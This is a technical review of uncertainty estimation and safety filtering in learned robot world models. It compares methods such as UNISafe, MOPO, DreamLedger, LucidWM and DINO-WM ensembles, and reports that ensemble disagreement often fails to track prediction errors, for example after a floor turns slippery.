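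Seo and colleagues set the margin δ to 0.05 for UNISafe and 0.2 for the ordinary filter, to compensate for the ordinary filter's inflated safety values. A higher margin makes a filter intervene sooner, so this choice favoured the ordinary filter. The difference in collapses is far too large to be due to chance. However, every replayed sequence had ended in failure, so a filter that froze the arm would have had a perfect score. The test does not measure how often UNISafe blocks a good move. It also does not separate collapses that resembled the 90 training failures from unfamiliar ones, so it is unclear how often preventing a collapse depended on the uncertainty score.

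### Unknown disturbances

Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur. Their guarantee covers the uncertainty detector but not the complete filter, whose value function is an approximation learned by reinforcement learning. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong even when its inputs are familiar, and that a Gaussian may poorly describe situations with several distinct outcomes.

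If the first assumption fails, the fallback policy may be unreliable. Seo and colleagues therefore add a rule that stops the robot and requests human help if the fallback action's disagreement also exceeds ε. In their Jenga examples, the robot continued when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. They illustrate this with a few scenes and do not report an error rate.

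The assumption of no disturbances does not hold for the heavier block, whose hidden weight does not affect u. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) confirms this weakness with a toy car. UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold when the car drove over a slippery patch.

A filter can account for hidden differences if its training data contain them. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* that ordinary latent filters overestimate safety because they use the average predicted outcome. Their method, LUCID, trains a second network to shift the predicted distribution towards failure. Two calibrated limits keep the shifted predictions plausible. One restricts their divergence from the original distribution, and the other excludes unfamiliar latent states. The filter then chooses actions that remain safe under the worst outcome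 within those limits.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied but were not visible. Seo and Bajcsy replayed each of 100 successful demonstrations under 20 physical settings. With LUCID, 77 demonstrations avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 11 for a filter based on average outcomes. LUCID's caution also meant that only 34% of its replays completed the task, and more than half neither succeeded nor failed. On a real arm serving a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, modelling the disturbances reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

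LUCID's limits also come from familiar trajectories. A block much heavier than any in the training data could move in a way those trajectories don't cover, and the filter would not account for that motion.

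## Ensemble disagreement over long imagined rollouts

UNISafe's ensemble scores one transition at a time, and when the robot is acting, each transition starts from a latent state that a recent camera image has corrected. Dreamer-style agents learn from imagined rollouts, which have no new images to correct them. Using disagreement to warn of errors in these rollouts means assuming that disagreement rises as the errors build up. That assumption comes from models whose states are short lists of physical measurements.

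### From joint angles to latent states

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings. If the policy practises inside a world model learned from those recordings, it tends to learn actions for which the model wrongly predicts a high reward, and there are no new trials to correct the mistake. Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, used uncertainty estimates to prevent this in simulated robots described by quantities such as joint angles and speeds.

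*MOReL* (2020), by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version compares the next states that the ensemble members predict and treats a pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a threshold. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown pair, it enters an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave, and the policy receives a large penalty. Fang and colleagues show that their energy threshold has the same structure, except that the rollout ends without that penalty.

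MOPO lets the rollout continue and lowers the reward instead. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a negative bonus, in contrast to MOReL's truncation. With uncertainty u and a weight λ, the policy learns from

r̃ = r − λu.

Suppose an imagined step has a reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 2. With λ = 1, MOPO reduces the reward to 3, so the step still scores higher than a safe step with a reward of 2. MOReL with an uncertainty threshold of 1 would stop the rollout at that step, however large the reward.

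Plan2Explore and LOMPO applied ensembles to latent models. Plan2Explore trains several small networks to predict the next latent state and rewards the agent for reaching transitions on which they disagree, so that it collects data where the model is weak. LOMPO instead subtracts latent disagreement from the reward, as MOPO does for physical states. Berger and colleagues list UNISafe among the later methods that assume disagreement works the same way in latent space.

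### Disagreement falls while the error grows

To test that assumption, Berger and colleagues needed a physical measure of error that did not depend on the latent space. Their experiment had five steps:

1. Train Dreamer agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. Use two kinds of RSSM, one with Gaussian and one with categorical latent variables, and five random seeds for each task.
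2. Alongside each agent, train five small networks to predict the next latent state. Measure their disagreement with a relative of the Jensen–Rényi divergence.
3. From each trained agent's rollouts, pick the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones.
4. Imagine ten rollouts of 50 steps from each starting point, with the policy choosing its actions from the imagined states.
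5. Replay the same actions in the simulator and measure the average distance between the predicted and the true body positions.

The last step requires a decoder that turns latent states into body positions. Berger and colleagues trained one together with each model and found that it hardly changed the agents' performance. For comparison, they ran rollouts in which the model received a new image at every step and predicted only one step ahead.

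In the imagined rollouts, physical error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but ensemble disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low from familiar states, and from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same level. Gaussian and categorical models behaved alike. When the models received a new image at every step, predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and the initially large error from unfamiliar states shrank. Rollouts with and without new images used the same decoder, so the decoder cannot be the main source of the growing error.

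Selection probably explains some of the fall in disagreement, because states chosen for extreme disagreement usually lead to less extreme ones, whatever the model does. It does not explain why disagreement stayed flat in rollouts from familiar states while the error increased. Berger and colleagues plot averages and standard deviations, so their results do not show how many bad rollouts a particular threshold would miss.

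The models also systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions, over 1,000 random starting states per trained agent. The predicted rewards were accurate when the models kept correcting the latent state with images. MOReL and MOPO should prevent this kind of error, but a penalty on disagreement has little effect once disagreement has returned to normal.

### The attractor explanation

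Berger and colleagues propose that the RSSM draws rollouts back towards regions of latent space that its training data cover well, which they call attractor behaviour. Suppose a simulated walker has begun to fall in an unfamiliar way. The model predicts a next state slightly closer to ordinary walking, uses that state as its next input, and after several steps predicts a normal stride. The ensemble members agree because they have all learned what follows a normal stride. Their predictions may even be correct for that transition, but they no longer describe the simulated walker, which has fallen to the ground.

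Disagreement can therefore show whether the model has learned the next transition from a given state, but not whether the rollout should have reached that state. In UNISafe's example, a toy car wrongly jumps to safety in a single step, and disagreement is high for that jump. An attractor could spread the same jump over many steps, each with low disagreement. In dense-reward tasks, where the agent receives some reward at almost every step, the well-covered regions also tend to contain successful behaviour, which would explain the inflated rewards.

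The evidence for the attractor is visual. Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions, drew arrows for the average direction of movement in each part of the plane, and plotted example rollouts on top. The rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main flow, whereas a model of physical states became unstable in the same analysis. The plots show only the best of five training runs for each task, and they reduce the Gaussian model's 230 dimensions to two. The physical-state model also used a different version of the cheetah environment. Berger and colleagues call the analysis qualitative and its results observations, not definitive findings, and they leave a formal description of the mechanism to future work.

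Replaying the actions measures the decoupling of disagreement from error directly, so that finding does not depend on those pictures. Whether a better uncertainty estimate would help depends on what causes the decoupling. Berger and colleagues suspect the cause is how models of this type learn their latent states, in which case the dynamics model itself would have to change. They mention the more exact inference of Becker and Neumann as one option.

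### A penalty that worked on real robots

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) reports the strongest positive result for long rollouts. Its model, RWM-U, predicts the body readings of a walking robot. The four-legged ANYmal D has 45 of these: the speed and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, and the position, speed and torque of each joint. A shared recurrent network feeds five output networks, and the uncertainty u is the variance of their predicted means.

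Li, Krause and Hutter plot trajectories from a model that predicts 50 times a second. After 32 steps of real readings, the model continued on its own outputs, and the ensemble variance rose along with the prediction error. The average predicted standard deviation, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, stayed low. Variance and error both rise with time, so part of their agreement may only reflect the length of the rollout. Li, Krause and Hutter do not compare rollouts of equal length to check whether those with higher variance also have larger errors.

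Training then used MOPO's formula on imagined rollouts of 100 steps. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high imagined rewards but collided or failed to walk when tested outside the model, so imagined reward alone would have been a poor guide to choosing λ. With λ at 2 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved. Setting λ to 1 produced stable walking on the real ANYmal D and on the humanoid Unitree G1.

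On the real ANYmal D, a policy trained on 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real transitions scored 0.91 on a normalised scale. The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. The score fell to 0.59 when 600,000 of the million training transitions were real. Li, Krause and Hutter attribute the drop to the lack of risky behaviour and failures in real recordings.

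RWM-U feeds predicted body readings back into the model, while an RSSM feeds back a latent state learned from images, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. RWM-U is also trained to reduce errors over eight consecutive predictions, so the difference in inputs may not be the only reason its uncertainty kept rising. The robot scores show that the uncertainty penalty improved the policies, but they don't establish whether it fell on the transitions the model predicted wrongly.

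### Discarding whole rollouts

The second positive result comes from a latent model. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds five small networks to DreamerV3 and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The agent receives a bonus for reaching uncertain states, as in Plan2Explore, and does not learn from imagined rollouts that are too uncertain.

Their filter compares each imagined step with other steps at the same depth. It flags a step if

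u > μ_t + 2σ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement t steps into a rollout. If at least a quarter of the steps have flags, the whole rollout is discarded. In a rollout of 16 steps, four flags would be enough. A separate threshold for each depth worked better than one for all depths, because disagreement rose with depth on all four of their benchmarks.

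In a simulated driving task, the full method earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. Even without the exploration bonus, the filter beat DreamerV3. But the collisions were more severe, with an average crash intensity of 3,064 against 2,449. On six robot-control tasks, the average score rose from 456.5 to 607.9. Liu, Peng and colleagues chose tasks on which DreamerV3 did much worse from images than from physical states, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

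Rising disagreement seems to conflict with what Berger and colleagues found, but the agents differ. A bonus for uncertainty encourages the policy to steer imagined rollouts towards uncertain states, and these networks predict the encoding of the next image instead of the next latent state. More importantly, Liu, Peng and colleagues measured rewards but did not replay the discarded rollouts in a simulator, so their filter could have improved learning without identifying the physically wrong rollouts.

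The rule would work less well if an attractor were present, for two reasons. First, an unfamiliar rollout whose disagreement returned to normal after three of 16 steps would have too few flags to be removed from the training data. Second, the thresholds adapt to the model's current output, so if disagreement at some depth is normally distributed, only about 2% of steps at that depth exceed the threshold, even when most of the rollouts are wrong.

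### Disagreement as a measure of danger

A system that refuses uncertain predictions may still act dangerously when its model is confident. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot that crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena, using a 32-beam distance sensor to avoid eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, a planner imagines 50 sequences of ten actions and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The cost is mainly the predicted distance to the goal plus λ times a risk term. The risk term is therefore a penalty like MOPO's, and the planner never refuses a sequence outright.

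Wang compared four risk terms with the same world model and planner. The first is ensemble disagreement. The second is a small classifier that predicts collisions, trained on about 50,000 recorded steps labelled by whether a collision followed. The other two use the distance sensor's geometry: the time until the planned path comes close to an obstacle, and the smallest distance to any obstacle along that path. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

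| Risk term | AUROC for collisions | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.60 | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision classifier | 0.97 | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | not given | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance | 1.00 | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement did not make the robot safer, but the evidence that it made the robot less safe is weaker. If the episodes were independent, a gap between 26% and 34% would arise by chance about 8% of the time. However, Wang used the same obstacle layouts for each setting, which could strengthen the comparison.

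The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative (−0.06). Once the sensor has picked up an obstacle, the model can predict what happens around it, so the ensemble's predictions agree. They differ more in open space where data are sparse. A penalty on disagreement can therefore push the robot towards places beside obstacles, where the model predicts well.

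Wang derives a rule from this for deciding whether a planner should use a signal. The rule is to test the signal on held-out cases with known outcomes and reject it if its correlation with the outcome is below 0.3 or its AUROC is below 0.65. Ensemble disagreement falls below both thresholds here.

However, the comparison puts disagreement at a disadvantage. The planner's cost has no other term for collisions, so at λ = 0 nothing discourages the robot from hitting an obstacle. Disagreement had to detect collisions on its own, while the smallest distance almost defines a collision. UNISafe adds uncertainty to a separate failure margin, a combination that Wang did not test. Wang also limits the claim to partially observed environments with abrupt costs, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better in fully observed environments with smooth dynamics.

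### Credit from past predictions

*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases refusal on a record of how earlier predictions turned out. Before the robot relies on a prediction, the system records it as a claim that later observations can confirm or refute, such as "the pushed object will end up within this circle". It groups the results by operating condition, region and how far ahead the prediction was made. If a category has fewer than 25 results, the system uses a broader one.

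The signal is called credit, the estimated probability that the next prediction will be correct. In the simulations, a small statistical model computes it from the success rate in the record, the number of results behind that rate, and several current signals, including the world model's confidence. If credit is at or above a threshold τ, the robot uses the prediction. Otherwise it relies on a shorter prediction, looks again, or touches the object to find out more.

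For a simulated quadrotor with a poorly trained world model, Li, Tian and colleagues chose τ = 0.75 from earlier flights, aiming for at most 20% failures among the predictions used. In 20 flights, the average number of used predictions that failed fell from 50.3 to 19.3, while the share of flights reaching the goal stayed at 68%. Refusing predictions at random would also reduce these failures, because fewer predictions would be used, so a separate comparison in simulated object-pushing matched the number of refusals. Random refusal had a failure rate 4.8 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7).

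They also checked the refusals directly, a test missing from most work on filtering. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the system carried out a random fifth of the actions it would otherwise have refused. At τ = 0.6, the predictions behind these actions failed 31% of the time, compared with 21% for those behind accepted actions. When they added obstacles to one part of the map, the figures were 72% and 20%.

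The comparison between credit and ensemble disagreement is mixed. In the quadrotor task, disagreement ranked predictions better than credit in the first set of runs and slightly worse in a second. Disagreement's threshold was less stable across random seeds. In the object-pushing task, credit achieved 94% success with 0.36 exploratory touches per episode, while disagreement achieved 79% with 0.64. Methods that touched the object in every episode used more touches than credit but succeeded more often, at least 98% of the time.

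On a real Franka arm, Li, Tian and colleagues used only the recorded success rate, with a threshold of τ = 0.816. The first 52 predictions for one cylinder were all correct. One more success and then twelve failures in a row lowered its success rate to 53/65, or 0.8154. The robot refused the next prediction, with one of its 14 permitted actions left. The success rate did respond to the change in outcomes, but the long history of success made it slow to fall. With only ten earlier successes, three failures would have brought it below the threshold.

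Refusal did not help the arm complete its tasks. It succeeded in 18 of 21 episodes with credit, 20 of 21 when it accepted every prediction, and 21 of 21 when it refused some at random. The failures with credit were partly due to the exploratory touch, which at first could stop short of a slippery object. After the researchers lengthened the touch, the arm succeeded in all 11 remaining episodes with credit, against 11 of 12 when it accepted everything. There were too few episodes to tell which policy works best, but the early failures show that the usefulness of a refusal depends on the action that replaces the prediction.

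### Doubt that accumulates

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, address the problem that a local signal can forget an earlier warning. Their method, LucidWM, works with categorical latent states. It treats the outputs that normally determine the next state's probabilities as amounts of evidence. If the total evidence for a latent variable is S, its doubt is

u = 2 / (2 + S).

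The doubt is 0.01 when S = 198 and 0.5 when S = 2. An added loss pushes the evidence towards zero everywhere, while the usual prediction loss keeps it higher for states and actions in the training data, so unfamiliar combinations should end up with little evidence. This addresses a weakness of ordinary classifiers and EBTs, whose losses don't constrain the overall level of their outputs.

The trust in a step is roughly one minus its average doubt, and LucidWM multiplies the trust of all steps so far. If three unfamiliar steps have trust 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.315. The product cannot rise again, even if every later step looks familiar, so a rollout that an attractor has drawn back to familiar states would keep its low trust. Multiplying trust does not solve the other problem that Berger and colleagues found. When a rollout starts from a familiar state and every step has minimal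 doubt, the product stays close to one while the physical error grows.

During training, the agent keeps low-trust rollouts but gives less weight to their later imagined rewards and more to a learned estimate of the value of earlier states. When acting, it can also turn away from its current course and choose again if uncertainty stays above a threshold for three frames.

Wen and colleagues first opened a sealed room in a maze and tested whether each score could tell images of the room from familiar ones. The table shows AUROCs for four world models. The latent ensemble measures disagreement among several added prediction networks.

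| World model | LucidWM's doubt | Latent ensemble | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Several scores fell below 0.5 because the new room had familiar walls and the models made confident predictions there. In a second test, Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and divided each score's new average by its old one. LucidWM had the highest ratio in every comparison, for example 2.33 against 1.04 for the latent ensemble with DreamerV3 on the cheetah task. These ratios are hard to compare between scores. A rise from 1 to 2 gives a ratio of 2, but adding 10 to both values reduces the ratio to 1.09 without changing which rollouts the score can detect.

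Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether trust identifies bad predictions. They rolled the model out for 15 steps from each of 480 real states, removed the 20% of steps with the lowest trust, and measured how much the average error fell. On the cheetah task, filtering by accumulated trust reduced the error by 32%, compared with 19% for filtering by single-step doubt. But removing the deepest steps worked about as well as using trust, since errors usually grow with depth. When they compared only steps at the same depth, filtering by trust still reduced the error on all three tasks, by up to 23%, while filtering by entropy had almost no effect on two of them. Trust therefore adds some information about which rollouts are wrong, beyond their length.

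The navigation result comes from a single pair of runs with the same policy. The researchers repainted part of a dead end in the maze and left its walls in place. Without the veto, the agent circled there until step 262 and reached its goal at step 362. With the veto, it turned away at step 24 and reached the goal at step 190. Across two altered maps, 143 of 145 vetoes occurred inside a changed room, so few were false alarms about familiar places.

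Wen and colleagues changed the maze's appearance and layout and the actions, but did not test a change in dynamics alone. Doubt, like the other scores computed before the robot acts, would not detect the heavier block.

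## A robot's model on a floor that turns slippery

A robot cannot tell from a score computed before a push that a block is heavier than usual. After the first push, a model with memory has evidence of the extra weight in its input, so its next predictions could become less certain. Khan and Šiljak tested this in *Nothing to Disagree About* by changing the physics of a simulated block-pushing task partway through each run and checking whether the members of an ensemble began to disagree. Zidan and colleagues call such ensembles "a practical remedy" for single networks' overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

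### A predictor on a frozen encoder

The test used DINO-WM, the world model that MEND also monitored. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (*DINO-WM*, 2024) built it from DINOv2, an image encoder whose weights stay frozen, and a transformer that learns to predict the next latent state from recent latent states and actions. Because the encoder never changes, it cannot collapse, so the model needs none of the safeguards against collapse that other joint-embedding models use. The model learns from recordings alone, without rewards.

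DINO-WM searches for actions with a low planning energy, which is the distance to the encoded goal. It samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. In the Push-T task, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a given position. DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 32% for the best of three earlier world models. Its success rate was only 34% in a version of the task with block shapes it had not seen in training, so a warning of unreliable predictions would be useful.

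DINO-WM predicts a single latent state without a variance, so Khan and Šiljak treat ensemble disagreement as the only uncertainty estimate that can be added to such a model. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another estimate, using a network trained to turn the predictor's internal features into a map of where each part of an object will probably be. In a block-lifting task, the block rose in 3% of trials when the maps gave a lift probability below 0.02, and in 91% when they gave at least 0.98. Planning with these maps raised success on Push-T from 86% to 94%. But Yin and colleagues did not test changed dynamics, and their network cannot recover information that the predictor has discarded.

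### Measuring errors in pixels

Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors of identical design, each on a resampled set of 4,000 recorded episodes. Each predictor receives three frames, along with the pusher's position and velocity and the action for each frame. It has to infer the block's position and motion from the images.

Distance between latent states does not show how far the predicted block is from the real one, so the researchers trained a probe, a small network that converts a latent state into the positions of the pusher and block and the block's angle. Physical error is the distance between the block position the probe reads from a prediction and the true position in the simulator. For scale, the picture is 512 pixels wide and the block's crossbar is 120 pixels long. The probe learns from the simulator's true positions, so it is a measuring tool for the experiment and not part of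 the robot.

The probe is not very precise compared with the errors it has to measure. On real frames from the simulated runs, its median error was 4.8 pixels, while the median error of the predictions was 7.9. To reduce this problem, Khan and Šiljak used 200 paired rollouts for each change. The two rollouts in a pair have the same starting state and actions, but the change occurs in only one. Dividing one rollout's error by the other's removes much of the probe's bias.

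They used the ensemble in two ways:

- **Open loop.** The model produces an imagined rollout from one real frame and a list of actions, as it does for a planner.
- **Monitoring.** The model predicts one step ahead from the last three real frames and receives new frames at every step.

If the floor becomes slippery during an open-loop rollout, the predictions stay the same because the model's input does not change. The tests of changed physics therefore used monitoring, where disagreement is most likely to reflect the change.

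### Ranking errors under familiar conditions

Disagreement tracked one-step prediction error well in familiar conditions. Over 9,400 predictions, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Some of this association arose because fast-moving blocks are harder to predict and also cause more disagreement. Among predictions with similar block movement, the correlation was still 0.41.

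The correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout. Disagreement grew roughly linearly over 50 steps, so Khan and Šiljak did not find the attractor behaviour that Berger and colleagues reported for RSSMs. But this growth adds little, because when the researchers pooled all steps, the step number ranked errors as well as disagreement did.

The same weakness appeared with unfamiliar actions. By step ten, they had raised the physical error from 38 to 99 pixels, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as high as with familiar actions.

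Ensemble disagreement can track error better in a model that predicts physical measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model* left open whether its ensemble variance tracked errors or only the length of the rollout. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement still tracked error with both the rollout and the depth held constant. But about half of the overall relationship came from differences between rollouts, so the pooled correlation would exaggerate how well disagreement identifies bad steps within a single rollout.

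### Task behaviour and random behaviour

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) studies five predictors for a simulated running cheetah that also use a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and measures error in the encoder's features instead of in pixels. When the states and actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with future error (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). With random behaviour, the correlation was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080), indistinguishable from zero.

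A follow-up varied the starting situations and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became less like the training data. Methods such as MOReL and MOPO rely on disagreement to keep a policy away from such unfamiliar situations and actions.

Vakalis averaged disagreement with a direct measure of distance from the training data, which slightly improved the ranking of errors for the five predictors. The same formula made the ranking worse for two other kinds of world model. For TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards, the correlation with error fell from 0.776 with disagreement alone to 0.756 with the average. For LeWorldModel, it fell from 0.417 to 0.388.

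The correlation of 0.678 concerns the model's features, and a model can predict most of its features well while getting the consequences of an action wrong. Vakalis briefly changed the cheetah's motor commands and measured the effect on its speed five steps later. A linear readout of the real later images explained about 39% of the variance in this effect. The same readout explained between −0.5% and 6% when applied to the predicted latent states. Predicting no effect would score zero. All five predictors had this fault, so it did not necessarily make them disagree. In Push-T, too, disagreement ranked latent error far better than physical error.

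### Changing the world during a run

In the main test, Khan and Šiljak either changed one condition midway through each run and left it changed, or shoved the block once. On the slippery floor, the block keeps sliding after a push instead of stopping. The table compares each quantity with its value in the matching run without the change. Surprise is the observed prediction error in latent space.

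| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Unseen shove of 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |
| Lighting | no real change | not given | × 1.13 |

The slippery floor nearly tripled the physical error, while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged runs flagged 2% of runs on the slippery floor, so a robot with this alarm would stop less often after the floor changed. If the robot used MOPO's formula on these one-step predictions, its penalty for uncertainty would also shrink by almost a quarter.

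The table's values for the shove come from the step on which it happens, before any frame in the model's input shows it, so disagreement could not have changed. Two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal value, and the alarm flagged 3% of runs. Surprise flagged 85% of runs on the step of the shove.

The lighting change, a pure appearance shift, caused the largest rise in disagreement, although the simulated physics stayed exactly the same.

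Two checks make the slippery-floor result more convincing. First, Khan and Šiljak compared the predicted position with the probe's reading of the real next frame, which removes bias common to both readings. The rise in physical error was then slightly larger, a factor of 3.04 instead of 2.79. Second, they compared steps with similar movement, because the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, which would normally raise disagreement. Disagreement still fell at every level of movement, to between 0.55 and 0.86 times its normal value.

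A separate experiment set the friction between the pusher and block to several fixed levels, but its results failed such checks. Disagreement fell as friction rose, mostly because the block moved less. The apparent rise in physical error came from the probe becoming less accurate. The researchers do not count this experiment as evidence.

### Removing the motion from past frames

Khan and Šiljak tested whether the predictor missed the slippery floor because the frozen encoder had discarded the evidence. They trained a small classifier to tell whether three encoded frames came from a run with or without the change. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 for the slippery floor and 1.00 for the lighting. The encoder therefore preserves some evidence of the slippery floor, although the classifier may have used differences in the block's path instead of direct signs of sliding. The AUROC was only 0.60 for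 the friction change, so the encoder may be part of the problem in that case.

The next experiment tested what the predictor does with this evidence. The researchers kept the current frame and the actions, and replaced the two earlier frames in one of two ways:

1. **Static history.** Both earlier frames become copies of the current one, which removes all motion.
2. **Swapped history.** Both earlier frames come from another run at the same time step, which changes the scene.

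On the slippery floor, a sliding block typically moved 46 pixels over the three frames. A predictor that used this motion could estimate that the block would move roughly another 23 pixels by the next frame, so deleting the motion should make its predictions much worse.

Changing the history made almost no difference. For the released version of DINO-WM, the median physical error was 16.4 pixels with the real history and 16.1 with the static one. Latent error fell by 2.5% for the released version and rose by 2 to 3% for the three ensemble members. The predicted block position typically moved by less than a pixel.

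Swapping the history raised latent error by 6 to 65%, depending on the model and the floor, and disagreement by 24 to 28%, so the predictor did use the earlier frames. Removing the motion raised disagreement by only 5%. The predictor seems to use earlier frames to recognise the scene, but not to infer the block's motion.

### Why the predictor never learned to use motion

In the training data, the block moves only while the pusher touches it. The predictor already receives the pusher's velocity, so the current frame and the action almost determine what the block will do next. Learning to estimate the block's velocity would hardly reduce the training loss. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this account by reporting that the released Push-T environment uses the strongest possible damping, so a block does not keep moving after a push.

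This may also explain why disagreement fell. A sliding block soon loses contact with the pusher, and in the training data a block that nothing touches stays where it is. All three members should therefore agree that the block will stay still, even when it is sliding after a push. Khan and Šiljak did not test this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues found the same failure in the released LeWorldModel for Push-T, which learns its own encoder. They turned off the damping and started pairs of runs from identical positions with opposite velocities. The real runs ended up more than 230 pixels apart after six seconds. The model received three frames of history, enough to determine the direction of motion, but its predictions separated by less than 1% of the true distance and had the right direction 47.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

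Other experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training data matter more than the basic design. They trained models with three frames of history on a freely moving ball, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, all systems where velocity strongly affects what happens next. In the same test, the predictions separated by 0.89, 1.12 and 0.21 times the true distance, respectively, so these models learned to use motion, though poorly for the cart.

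DreamerV3 showed a related weakness in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026), which varied the friction under a simulated walker that the model controlled. When friction became very low, the walker's reward fell from about 650 to 200. A measure of how the walker's motion changed from step to step varied with friction in real runs but stayed flat in imagined ones. The imagined rollouts started from only five observed frames, which cover less than one cycle of the walker's gait and may not have contained enough evidence of the slippery ground. The test therefore does not show that DreamerV3 ignored available information.

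### Why more varied members would not help

Ensemble disagreement can't reveal a change in dynamics if every member ignores the part of the input that changes. Making the members more varied, a common suggestion for improving disagreement, doesn't help if they all still ignore that part. Suppose the members use only g(x), part of the input x, and member i predicts fᵢ(g(x)). If the change alters x but not g(x), each member's prediction stays the same, and so does any statistic computed from the predictions, such as their spread or largest difference.

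For example, three ensemble members might predict that a block will be at positions 100, 101 and 102 because all three model it as stopping after a push. On a slippery floor, it slides to 123. Training them from different random initial weights might widen the predictions to 98, 101 and 104, but the spread would be just as wide on the normal floor, so it would not help detect the change.

The argument assumes that every ensemble member ignores the block's motion. If one member used it and predicted 123, that member would disagree with the others on the slippery floor and agree with them on the normal one. Members that use different evidence could therefore help, but varying only their starting weights would not. Khan and Šiljak expect little benefit from more diverse members because all of them would train on the same data, which does not reward using motion. They propose testing members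 with different encoders but have not done so.

The same frozen model can help detect a change in one of its inputs, such as the action. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues studied arms that rotate or rescale every command. Khan and Šiljak had also tested a sluggish arm, but neither disagreement nor surprise responded to it. Li, Yang and colleagues explain that surprise can even fall when an arm moves less than it should, because there is less movement to predict wrongly.

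The method calculates how DINO-WM's prediction would change under each possible distortion of the command, then looks for errors in those directions. It detected the distortion in all 113 tests on Push-T and a cube-moving task, with no false alarms in held-out normal runs. The tests pooled evidence from 50 episodes at a time, so a single robot would usually need longer to detect a small distortion.

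### Weak members and a single task

All the results on changed physics come from one task, one world model and three ensemble members. Each member had only about 5% of the released model's training steps, and their latent error on familiar data was more than twice that of the released model. Disagreement usually shrinks with more training, so a better-trained ensemble would have different absolute scores and perhaps different alarm rates. Khan and Šiljak argue that ratios between paired runs are less sensitive to undertraining. Every pair of members also gave the same pattern as all three together.

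The experiment with past frames is stronger evidence because the fully trained released model gave the same result. But disagreement can't be measured with a single model, so the evidence that it fell on the slippery floor still comes from the undertrained ensemble members. The past-frame experiment also covers only one-step predictions from three frames. A model with a longer history or one trained on several kinds of floor might behave differently.

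### Giving a model reasons to read motion

Training on floors with different friction would make the block's motion useful for prediction. Khan and Šiljak expect this to fix the slippery-floor case, but not the general problem. Learning about a property that stayed constant in training, such as the block's weight, would still not improve the model's predictions during training.

Another approach is to give the predictor the object's velocity directly. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) compares several ways of estimating velocity for a robot that handles moving objects. With a cup on a conveyor belt, the robot scored 97.3% when a separate program measured motion between frames, and 80.4% when the world model inferred it from encodings of the same three frames. Without any velocity input, it scored zero. A predictor given an accurate velocity could detect that the block is still sliding, but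 not how slippery the floor is.

Estimating a hidden property usually takes a longer history. *FlowMo-WM* (2026) uses one network to estimate an object's motion from the last eight frames and another to estimate slow, hidden drift from differences between commanded and observed movement over the last 32 steps. Such a model could adapt its predictions to a slippery floor instead of only warning about it. It is not yet known whether an ensemble of these models would disagree on a floor unlike any in training, since the members could all infer the same wrong friction.

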